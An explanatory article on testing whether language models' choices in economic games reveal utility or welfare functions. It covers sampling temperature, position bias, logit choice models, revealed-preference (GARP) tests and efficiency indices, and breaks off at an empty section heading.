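# Whether language models' choices in games reflect a goal or a welfare function

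## Games, utility functions and welfare functions

Economists often study what people value by having them play short games for money, in which each choice determines how much the player and the others receive. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same games to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The models' answers look like choices, but researchers disagree about whether they reflect a goal, such as a high payoff (the points or money a game assigns to a player) for the model itself, a high total for all players, or an equal split.

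In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, that it was a decision maker paired with another player. They asked it to divide $100 and reply with a single whole number, the amount for the other player. On average the model gave away 46.4% of the money. People in the same position give away about 28%, according to a 2011 meta-analysis. Calling the model a "selfish" decision maker in the prompt lowered its average to 22.1%, while calling it "generous" raised the average only to 49.1%.

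An offer of nearly half is hard to interpret. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) notes that when people share money like this, researchers often attribute it to altruism, fairness norms or concern for self-image. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar task to eight models and found that most centred on a 50/50 split. Its possible explanations include biases from training, the absence of any self-interest or goals, and a habit of falling back on fairness as the safe answer, though it adds that these are hard to separate.

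### What a choice by a language model is

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. When a model "chooses" 50 in a game, the number is the result of such a draw.

How much a model's answers vary between draws depends on the temperature, which the experimenter sets. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 a model answers "50" with probability 0.8 and "0" with probability 0.2, odds of 4 to 1. At T = 0.6 the odds become 4 to the power 1/0.6, or about 10 to 1, and the same model answers "50" in 91% of draws. Einwiller and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, while Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026),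 in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used 0.6, so readers can't directly compare the raw frequencies from such studies.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the model's average choice from its token probabilities instead of sampling answers. They took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one and used them to compute the average amount. Their 46.4% is therefore a mean, which the model could not have given as an answer because the prompt allowed only whole numbers. Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer at length and then had the same model reduce its answer to figures, so each choice in their data depends on both steps. They dropped refusals and invalid replies.

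Participants in laboratory experiments usually take their winnings home, but Llama receives nothing because the $100 exists only in the prompt. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write that LLMs "don't actually want anything". They use "preference" to mean a regular way of responding to incentives, norms and context. They also warn that a model trained on economics texts may recognise a famous game and answer as an economics student would.

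### Four games

Llama played the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, splits a fixed sum with a recipient who has no say. A dictator who cares only about their own money keeps the whole sum.

In the ultimatum game, the recipient can refuse the offer, and then both players get nothing. If both care only about money, the proposer offers the smallest possible amount and the recipient accepts it. A selfish proposer who expects the recipient to refuse a low offer has a reason to offer more.

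In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tests 25 models on a version in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

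In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to put into a common account that benefits everyone. In Zhang and colleagues' version, four players start with $20 each, and every player receives half of the total contributions plus whatever they kept. Each contributed dollar therefore returns only 50 cents to the contributor but $2 to the group as a whole.

If all four contribute everything, each ends with $40. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with $50 and the others with $30 each.

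The models Affonso tested cooperated in between 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) and 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) of cases, compared with roughly 37% for people in one-shot versions of the dilemma. A cooperation rate doesn't show why a player cooperated. Abels and colleagues point out that a player may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because it hopes for cooperation in return, or because it has misjudged the other player.

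The dictator game removes most of this problem because the recipient cannot retaliate, so *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes it as a pure measure of prosociality. The measure is less pure with language models. Cook and colleagues used a variant in which the recipient may refuse, but a refusal leaves the dictator with the whole pot, so the dictator has no reason to fear one. Microsoft's Phi 4 nevertheless justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept such offers. Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered zero and explained that it was betting the other player would accept something rather than nothing. Both explanations would make sense in the ultimatum game, but not in this one. Either the models were responding to a different game from the one in the prompt, or their explanations had little to do with their offers. Some models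 in the same study also moved from offering near zero to near half the pot when the prompt made them a player instead of an adviser.

### Utility, social preference, welfare and goal

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, such that the chooser picks, or tends to pick, the outcome with the higher number. For a chooser who always picks the best option, only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling all of them changes nothing. The definition does not require the chooser to have feelings or calculate anything.

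A social preference is a utility function of a player that gives weight to other players' payoffs or to the gap between payoffs. A simple one is

u = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × other's payoff,

where a runs from 0 (only one's own payoff counts) to 1 (only the other's does).

A welfare function ranks outcomes for a group based on everyone's payoffs. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) gives formulas for three that recur in this literature. The utilitarian function uses the total or, equivalently, the average. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses the smallest payoff. The Nash function, named after the mathematician John Nash, uses the product, usually expressed as the geometric mean. All three are impartial, meaning that their value stays the same if the players swap payoffs. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training assistants with a welfare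 function over the user and the model, writes this condition as W(U, L) = W(L, U).

A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at, such as the highest total payoff available in a game. Researchers disagree about whether saying that a system has a goal is ever more than a useful way to describe its behaviour.

Suppose a player must pick one of three allocations, with its own payoff written first. Bold marks the highest value in each column.

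| Allocation (self, other) | Own payoff | Total | Smallest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | **9** | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| (4, 10) | 4 | **14** | 4 | **40** |
| (6, 6) | 6 | 12 | **6** | 36 |

A selfish chooser takes (9, 1), a maximiser of the total takes (4, 10) and a maximiser of the smallest payoff takes (6, 6). A maximiser of the product also takes (4, 10), and so does a self-denying chooser with a = 1, since 10 is the most the other player can get. One choice of (4, 10) is therefore not enough to tell whether the chooser is maximising the total, the product or the other player's payoff.

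The total and the product are in fact two members of one family of welfare functions, which GTAlign also uses. For payoffs x and y it is

W = ((x^r + y^r) / 2)^(1/r).

The function equals the average payoff at r = 1, approaches the geometric mean as r approaches 0, and approaches the smallest payoff as r falls towards minus infinity. In the table, (4, 10) scores higher than (6, 6) for every r above about −0.5. If we know that a chooser has a function from this family and see it take (4, 10), we learn only that its r is in that range.

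A choice of (6, 6) rules out the simple weighted sum above, because no value of a makes it the best option. As a rises, the chooser switches directly from (9, 1) to (4, 10) at a = 5/14. But the choice is still ambiguous, because it fits a concern for the worst-off player and a dislike of gaps between payoffs equally well. Engelmann and Strobel (2004) encountered the same ambiguity with human subjects in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*. A leading theory of inequality aversion predicted the subjects' choices better than its main rival, apparently because its predictions matched those of a concern for the smallest payoff.

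A better menu can distinguish between these objectives. Among (9, 1), (2, 14), (5, 9) and (6, 6), maximising own payoff selects (9, 1), maximising the total selects (2, 14), maximising the product selects (5, 9) and maximising the smallest payoff selects (6, 6). Swapping the two players' payoffs can also help. This changes the original menu to (1, 9), (10, 4) and (6, 6). A chooser who maximises the total then moves from (4, 10) to (10, 4), which is the same division with the roles reversed, while one who counts only the other player's payoff moves from (4, 10) to (1, 9).

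Published test material also contains such overlaps. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate their fairness criteria with three goods for two people who value them differently. One allocation gives payoffs of 80 and 40, the highest total. Another gives 45 and 65, the highest minimum. A third gives 35 each, which is equal but leaves one good unused. The product of the payoffs is again highest where the total is, at 3,200 against 2,925 for the second allocation.

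The chooser in their example is an outside planner who receives no share, so its choices cannot be selfish. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) similarly had models allocate resources to others, and reports that by default they strongly favoured a higher total, often with severe inequality as a result. The models also readily changed their allocations under social persuasion. So even when a model acts only as a planner, a welfare function that fits its choices under one prompt may not fit them under another.

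### Three claims of increasing strength

The sentence "this model prefers equal splits" can carry three different claims, and evidence for one is not yet evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the choices are not random. A choice is systematic if its probability depends in a repeatable way on some feature of the situation. Llama's offers are clearly systematic, since one word in the prompt halves them. A model that always picked the allocation listed first in the prompt would also be choosing systematically, even though its choices would not depend on the payoffs.

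A stronger claim is that some function fits the choices, meaning that one rule for scoring outcomes gives higher scores to the options the model tends to pick. The model with the list habit picks (9, 1) over (6, 6) when they are listed in one order and (6, 6) over (9, 1) when they are listed in the other, so no function of the payoffs fits its choices. But a fit means little when there are few choices. Any single pick from the table above fits some function, and (4, 10) fits at least three.

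The strongest claim is that this function, or a goal that goes with it, produces the choices. A function can predict every choice without playing any part in producing them. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that "50" is the usual answer to a question about dividing $100. A utility function that penalises gaps between payoffs will fit its offers. So will the one in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, in which giving less than the social norm causes a dictator psychological disutility. Abels and colleagues say that their own model of choice may describe the pattern even if the LLM never computes the values in it.

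Economists treat this as a problem of identification, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same. If two explanations predict the same offer in every dictator game, more dictator games will not help us choose between them, but a game in which they predict different offers might. Zhang and colleagues instead altered Llama's internal activity while holding the prompt fixed. The offers moved in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the altered features help cause the offers. This does not show that Llama ranks outcomes by a function of the payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features may capture only part of the process.

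## Telling systematic choices from random ones

A choice is random relative to some feature if knowing that feature doesn't help predict the choice. If a model always picks the option the prompt lists first, its choices are random relative to the payoffs but not relative to the order of the options. The cooperation rate alone isn't enough to tell whether choices depend on the payoffs or the order.

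### A worked example

Suppose three models each play 200 one-shot rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with options called "cooperate" and "defect". The prompt lists "cooperate" first in 100 rounds and "defect" first in the other 100.

| Model | Cooperates when "cooperate" comes first | Cooperates when "defect" comes first | Cooperates overall | Takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List-follower | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
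| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Steady cooperator | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The overall cooperation rate identifies the steady cooperator. A player who tossed a fair coin 200 times would cooperate between 43% and 57% of the time in about 95% of such experiments, so chance is a very poor explanation of 80%. Comparing the two orders distinguishes the list-follower from the coin-flipper, since both cooperate about half the time overall. The cooperation rates in two sets of 100 coin tosses rarely differ by more than 14 percentage points, while the list-follower's two rates differ by 100.

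The steady cooperator passes both tests, yet its choices may have nothing to do with the payoffs. It could be responding to the word "cooperate", or reproducing the usual answer to a famous game. We can check by giving it a game in which each player gets 1 point if both cooperate, 3 points if only one defects and 5 points if both defect. Each defection adds 2 points to both players' payoffs, so defecting is better for a selfish player and for one who wants to maximise the total or the lowest payoff. If the model still cooperates in 80% of rounds, a concern for payoffs doesn't explain its behaviour, whereas a drop to 20% would show that the payoffs affect its choices.

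### What each test can detect

The simplest test is to send the same prompt many times. Often the answers hardly vary. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies verdicts on questions rather than choices in games, collected 33 answers from each model to each question. In 82.7% of these model-question pairs, all 33 answers were the same. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take 75% of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. The models' choices were much closer to deterministic than people's. But a hundred identical answers to one prompt are little more evidence of what drives the choice than a single answer, because a model that merely followed a fixed list of responses would also give the same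 answer every time.

Temperature makes such results harder to interpret. If a model gives answer A with probability 51% at a temperature of 1, it gives A in 98% of draws at 0.01 and practically always as the temperature approaches 0. A low temperature can thus make a near-tie look like a firm preference. It cannot change which of two single-token answers has the higher score, and if the scores are exactly equal, the model stays at 50/50 at every temperature. Whether a model's answers vary therefore does not show whether the payoffs influenced them. When a model writes out its reasoning first, temperature also affects the reasoning, so the final answers may not follow this pattern.

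Swapping the order of the options is easy and can have very large effects. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve models with publicly available weights play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3-14B cooperated in 85% of choices and Llama-3.1-8B in 94%. When he swapped the order of the two actions without changing the wording or payoffs, cooperation fell by 58 percentage points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. Most models were less sensitive than this. Of 71 comparisons that changed only how the prompt presented the same information, 8 showed a statistically significant shift. The models were fairly small, however, and ran on a single consumer graphics card.

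An order effect can reverse when the answer format changes, even within one model. In the order checks of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its verdict in its own words, but towards the last option by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Researchers therefore can't measure the bias in one answer format and use that figure to correct results in another.

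Option names need to be checked in the same way as positions. Suppose a model always picks the letter J, and J stands for cooperation in half of the rounds under each order. The model will cooperate 50% of the time in both orders, just like one that chooses at random. To address this, Affonso drew one of six neutral letter pairs for each trial and, in every round, shuffled which letter meant cooperation and which option came first. A model that always picked the option in the same position would still cooperate about half the time under this design. Such a habit can't explain the 1.5% cooperation rate he found for GPT-5 Nano, but it could explain a rate near 50%. Ruling it out in that case would require splitting the results by position and letter.

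The same habit can even imitate a social preference. Saponara and colleagues measured social value orientation, an angle that summarises how much weight a chooser gives to another person's payoff relative to its own. The chooser picks one of nine allocations in each of six lists, and the angle is

arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50)).

Angles between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative, and those between about −12° and 22° as individualistic. With the lists in the order that the study's prompts use, a model that always took the first allocation would average 78.3 points for itself and 66.7 for the other person, giving an angle of 30°, which counts as cooperative. If the lists were reversed, the same model would average 81.7 and 58.3, giving an angle of 15°, which counts as individualistic. Reversing the lists lowered the measured angle on average across the eight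 models, as a habit of taking the first allocation would, though GPT-5.4's angle rose.

Researchers also compare a model with a player who chooses uniformly at random, but this comparison needs care because random play can produce plausible averages. On the six lists above, it gives an angle of about 23°, almost exactly on the border between the two labels. In the public goods game, a random player gives half the endowment on average, which is roughly what people give in the first round. Eight of the eleven models for which Bin Tareaf had enough data matched that human average. At least some of them weren't choosing at random, because their contributions varied too little. In groups of four random players, the average contribution would vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 15% of the endowment, whereas for Qwen3-14B it was zero to two decimal places.

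Choosing systematically is different from choosing as people do. Saponara and colleagues gave the models preference profiles from human participants to imitate. In one version of the centipede game, a player that chose by coin toss still matched the human results more closely than six of the eight models did. People vary in how they play this game, and most of the models varied too little.

A dominated option is worse than another option in every respect that could matter to the chooser. Taking it suggests that the choice doesn't follow the payoffs, or that the chooser has misread them. In games, the option must be worse for both players, because accepting less for oneself may be generosity. Refusing half the pot in the ultimatum game qualifies, since both players then get nothing. Bin Tareaf gave models a fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, and Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused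 essentially all of them. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered models a choice between money now and $1,000 later. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models sometimes chose $0 now over money in the future.

Ross and colleagues treated such answers as failures of competence and excluded the models from the analysis. This was an early attempt to check that a model could handle a game before fitting a utility function to its play. They sampled each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1. For the ultimatum game, a model had to work out correctly what each player would receive, and at least 80% of its responses had to be valid. For gambles, it had to accept sure amounts above some point and reject those below it. For delayed payments, it had to value money less the longer the delay, and always prefer some money to none. Of nine models, six passed the test for the ultimatum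 game, three for delayed payments, and only two, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, for gambles.

The ultimatum check tests arithmetic, but the other two test whether the choices are consistent, so the models that remain will look consistent partly because the researchers removed the inconsistent ones. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may pass without understanding the game, or may have memorised earlier studies.

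Comprehension remains a problem with newer models. Five of the eight that Saponara and colleagues tested answered the original participants' comprehension questions correctly more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23%. The researchers kept all eight, and GPT-5.4 Mini, when given human profiles to imitate, came closest of all to human play in one version of the game, so matching human play doesn't prove that a model understands the rules. A model's misreading of the rules can also look like a strange preference. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the size of the penalties in a Vietnamese version of the prisoner's dilemma and maximised them.

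The most informative test is to change the payoffs so that a different option becomes best. Bin Tareaf did this in the ultimatum game by paying responders 40 points whenever they refused. A responder that maximizes its own payoff should then refuse any offer below 40, while one that reproduces the human habit of refusing offers below about a third of the pot should switch at around 30. The two differ only on offers between 30 and 40.

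Refusing an offer paid 40 in the changed game, and only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, put its threshold there. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was also the only model trained to reason before answering, so we can't tell whether reasoning made the difference. Qwen3-32B refused 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have paid more, which suggests a remembered norm. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both the original game and the changed one. If a refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing, this is consistent with a wish to maximise the total, but it is equally consistent with a habit of answering "accept".

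### The logit rule, precision and lapses

Choices that do depend on payoffs are seldom perfectly regular. Economists describe them with random utility models, in which the chooser maximises utility plus a random term. In the most common of these, the logit rule, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(precision × utility). Writing λ for the precision and u for the utility,

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ).

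Suppose a chooser that values the total payoff faces the allocations (9, 1), (6, 6) and (4, 10), whose totals are 10, 12 and 14. At λ = 0, it chooses each a third of the time. At λ = 0.5, it chooses (4, 10) 67% of the time, (6, 6) 24% of the time and (9, 1) 9% of the time. At λ = 2, it chooses (4, 10) 98% of the time.

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of precision (λ) and utility, so doubling all utilities and halving λ leaves them unchanged. If λ stays fixed, scaling up every payoff by the same factor makes choices less random, even though the best option stays the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Mistral Large defected more often in the prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs were larger, as the rule predicts for a player that values its own payoff.

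Under the logit rule, mistakes are common when two options are almost equally good and very rare when one is far better. Real choosers sometimes get easy questions wrong too. A lapse rate ε allows for this by assuming that, in a fraction ε of cases, the chooser ignores the utilities and picks uniformly among the n options:

P(i) = (1 − ε) × exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ) + ε/n.

Leaving lapses out of the fit can distort the estimate of precision, λ. Suppose λ is really 0.5 and two options differ by 20 units of utility. The logit rule alone predicts about one mistake in 22,000 choices. If a language model makes one mistake in 100 such choices, a fit without lapses has to lower λ to about 0.23. It then predicts that the model will pick the better of two options 2 units apart in 61% of cases, when the true figure is close to 73%. For language models, it may be more realistic to assume that a lapse picks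 the first option listed than that it picks uniformly at random.

If a model always picks the better option, its choices can rule out low values of its precision, λ, but can't give a best estimate. Suppose a model picks the better of two options, 2 units apart, in 20 draws out of 20. The probability of this result is 8% if λ = 1, 70% if λ = 2 and 99.9% if λ = 5, and it keeps rising towards 100% as λ grows. Choices near indifference are much more useful. In a logit model, the information in a draw is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the two options, so a draw at p = 0.5 carries about 25 times as much information as one at p = 0.99. Researchers can therefore look for menus on which the model's choices vary, or read its token scores, which show the size of the gap between the options even when the sampled answers never change.

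### Coherent about risk and return, sensitive to position

Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that when a model answers with a single token, such as A or B, its choice has the exact form of a logit model. The softmax rule turns each token's score into a probability, with the score in the place of utility and 1/temperature in the place of precision. Sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest sum. The random numbers are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, multiplied by the temperature. One can prove the equivalence by fixing the draw for one token, calculating the probability that every other token has a lower sum, and averaging over all possible draws, which gives the softmax formula.

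This holds for any model that works this way, including the list-follower, whose "utility" would be higher for the letter A. The formula alone is therefore not evidence that a model prefers one of the things A and B stand for over the other. To be evidence of that, the scores must be consistent with one another across different prompts, and Buchanan and Foster devised six diagnostics to check whether they are.

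Their prompts offered two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. They tested twelve models without reasoning. Seven have public weights: Gemma 2 and 4, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and Ministral 3. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The maximum score on every diagnostic is 1.

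| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the labels in the menu | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | A and B are equally likely when they are the same portfolio | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk is more likely | 1.000 | 1.000 |
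| Transitivity | If X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Gradual change from a worse portfolio to a better one passes a point of indifference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third, dominated portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The models were coherent about economic content. They recognised better portfolios, responded smoothly to changes in risk and return, and rarely ranked portfolios in a circle. They did much worse when a change should have made no difference. An independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added to the menu. Buchanan and Foster suspect that this failure and the position bias are closely related, because Gemma 4 is at the bottom on both.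 But across all twelve models in their results, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scores 0.000 for reflexivity and 0.802 for independence.

The high scores for monotonicity, transitivity and continuity were calculated after correcting for position. Buchanan and Foster presented each menu twice, swapping the portfolios the second time, and took half the difference between the two log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of A over B). Suppose a model favours portfolio X over Y by 1 unit and label A over B by 2. With X as A, the log-odds are 1 + 2 = 3, and with Y as A, they are −1 + 2 = 1. Half the difference is 1, which is the model's preference for X. But the model would most likely answer A in both orders, so a user who asked only once would probably get whichever portfolio came first.

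Position bias is more common when the two portfolios are closer in appeal. For the seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs of menus in which a model favoured the same label in both layouts. They found none among the 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio was plainly better. The share was 14% when higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive. These figures, from the paper's appendix, undercut a claim in its main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it arises only between identical portfolios. Most interesting questions about preferences involve trade-offs, where position bias can determine which option a model chooses.

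With position averaged out, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.0114 for Ministral 3. If the choice is between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and a return of 14% with a standard deviation of 35%, the switch comes at β = 0.0063. The fitted function for Qwen 3 8B therefore favours the riskier portfolio and the one for Ministral 3 the safer.

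Precision varied far more than risk aversion. At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. These values imply that when two portfolios are 3 units of utility apart, Llama picks the better one 53% of the time and Gemma 99%. The fitted model has no lapse rate. For the public language models, it explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps after the position correction.

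Buchanan and Foster then checked their method on a model whose utility function they had chosen. They retrained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and recovered estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both estimates are close, but they miss their targets by about four standard errors, and the paper wrongly places the targets inside the 95% confidence intervals. The training also penalised position bias directly, and reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99, so the bias is avoidable. Asking four of the small models to explain their reasoning before choosing didn't remove the bias. The estimated bias towards the first option grew in three of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, where it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 units of log-odds, and it changed direction in Qwen 3 8B.

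## Whether one utility function can fit the choices

Buchanan and Foster fitted a specific formula to their models' choices between portfolios. A bad fit could have meant only that the formula was wrong. Economists have a test that avoids this problem by checking whether any utility function from a very broad class could fit a set of choices.

### Two budgets for giving

Suppose a player divides 100 tokens between itself and another person, and the tokens buy points at prices that change between rounds. In round 1, a point costs one token for the player and two tokens for the other person. In round 2, these prices are swapped. With x for the points the player keeps and y for the points it gives, the budgets are

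x + 2y = 100 in round 1, and 2x + y = 100 in round 2.

Suppose the player chooses (20, 40) over (50, 25) in round 1 and (40, 20) over (25, 50) in round 2. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but no utility function that rises with both people's payoffs can explain both. In round 1, the player seems to rank (20, 40) above (40, 20), because it rejected (50, 25), which gives both people more than (40, 20). In round 2, it seems to rank them the other way, because it rejected (25, 50), which gives both people more than (20, 40).

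Many simple rules never produce such a conflict:

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | A function that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | Own payoff |
| Maximise the total | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | Total |
| Equalise the payoffs | (33.3, 33.3) | (33.3, 33.3) | Smallest payoff |
| Spend half the tokens on each person | (50, 25) | (25, 50) | Product |

The player who keeps everything could have chosen (50, 0) in round 1 but could not have chosen (100, 0) in round 2, so its choices imply a ranking in only one direction. All four rules pass, so passing shows that some utility function fits the choices, but not which one.

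A model can follow the rule in the last row without using the prices, by answering "50" every time. If a point costs p tokens for the player and q for the other person, a player that spends s of its 100 tokens on itself gets s/p points, and the other person gets (100 − s)/q. The product of the two is highest at s = 50, whatever the prices. A model that answers "50" out of habit therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises the product of the payoffs, on every budget of this kind. Any other fixed split, such as always keeping 70 tokens, also passes.

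### GARP and Afriat's theorem

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the general condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), for any number of rounds and goods. Let xₜ be the choice in round t (here a pair of payoffs), pₜ the prices in that round and pₜ·xₜ the cost of the choice.

- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, which means that the player could have afforded xₛ in round t.
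- xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.
- GARP requires that whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

If the player's choices rank one outcome at least as high as another, the player must never pick the second when the first would have been cheaper. In the example, (20, 40) cost only 80 tokens when the player spent 100 on (40, 20), and (40, 20) cost only 80 when the player spent 100 on (20, 40).

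Afriat's theorem (1967) shows that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the payoffs fits them all. Concave means that extra points never add more utility than earlier ones did. If the function didn't have to increase with the payoffs, any choices would pass the test, because a function that gave every outcome the same value would fit them.

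The theorem also supplies a way to build a function that fits. One looks for a number uₜ and a positive number mₜ for each round such that, for every pair of rounds,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + mₜ × pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the choice in round t and mₜ is the value of an extra token. If such numbers exist, the function U(x) = the smallest of uₜ + mₜ × pₜ·(x − xₜ) over all rounds fits the choices. For the player who spends half its tokens on each person, u = 100 and m = 1 work in both rounds. This gives the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, which equals the total payoff plus the smaller payoff. It fits the two choices as well as the product does, although (100, 0) scores the same as the player's choice in round 1. The theorem allows such ties because it requires only that no affordable outcome scores higher than the player's choice.

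### Measuring the size of a violation

A single slip is enough to break GARP, so researchers usually report how serious the violations are. The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. To calculate it, one shrinks the budgets by a factor e when making the comparisons, so that xₜ counts as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if

pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ.

The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e between 0 and 1 for which no conflict remains. In the example, each choice would have cost 80 of the 100 tokens in the other round, so the conflict disappears once e falls below 0.80, and the CCEI is 0.80. The player behaves as if it were willing to waste a fifth of its budget. In the worst possible pair on these budgets, (0, 50) followed by (50, 0), the player spends everything on the more expensive side both times, and the CCEI is 0.50.

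Another measure of the waste is the money the player could lose to a trader. The trader buys (40, 20) for 80 tokens at round 1 prices and sells it to the player for 100 in round 2, and buys (20, 40) for 80 at round 2 prices and sells it to the player for 100 in round 1. These trades earn 40 tokens on sales of 200.

A CCEI of 1 doesn't guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose the player chooses (20, 40) in round 1 and the equal split (33.3, 33.3) in round 2. The equal split costs exactly 100 tokens in round 1, so (20, 40) is revealed preferred to it. But the player chose the equal split in round 2 when (20, 40) was cheaper, so GARP fails. Any reduction in the budgets, however small, removes the round 1 comparison, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that such ties in cost almost never happen if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range and each choice depends only on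 the prices and budget in its own round.

### How often random choices would pass

Passing is weak evidence if a player who chose at random would probably pass too. In the two-round example, a conflict arises only if the player keeps fewer than 33.3 points in round 1 and gives fewer than 33.3 in round 2. A player who picks a random point on each budget line does each of these a third of the time, so it does both one time in nine and passes 89% of the time. If each of the two budgets came up 12 times, with a new random choice each time, about 98% of such players would fail. More rounds help only if the budget lines cross, because no pair of choices can conflict when one budget is larger than the other at the same prices.

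Economists call a test's ability to catch violations its power. To measure it, they use a method that Bronars proposed in 1987, simulating many players who choose at random from the experiment's budgets and reporting the percentage who break GARP. A figure close to 100% means only that the test catches random choosers, and a model that always answers "50" would still pass every time.

Most tests on language models use only two goods, such as money for oneself and money for another person. With two goods, any cycle among choices already contains two choices that contradict each other directly, as Rose proved in 1958. With three or more, choices can be compatible in pairs and still form a cycle. Suppose a planner has 60 tokens to spend on points for Ann, Ben and Cara:

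| Round | Price for Ann | Price for Ben | Price for Cara | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 30 points to Ann |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 points to Ben |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 30 points to Cara |

In round 1 the planner could have given Ben 30 points for half the money, so it ranks 30 points for Ann above 30 for Ben. By the same reasoning, it ranks Ben above Cara in round 2 and Cara above Ann in round 3. Any two of these rounds are consistent, but all three together violate GARP. This kind of inconsistency can never appear in a two-person design.

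### Budget experiments with language models

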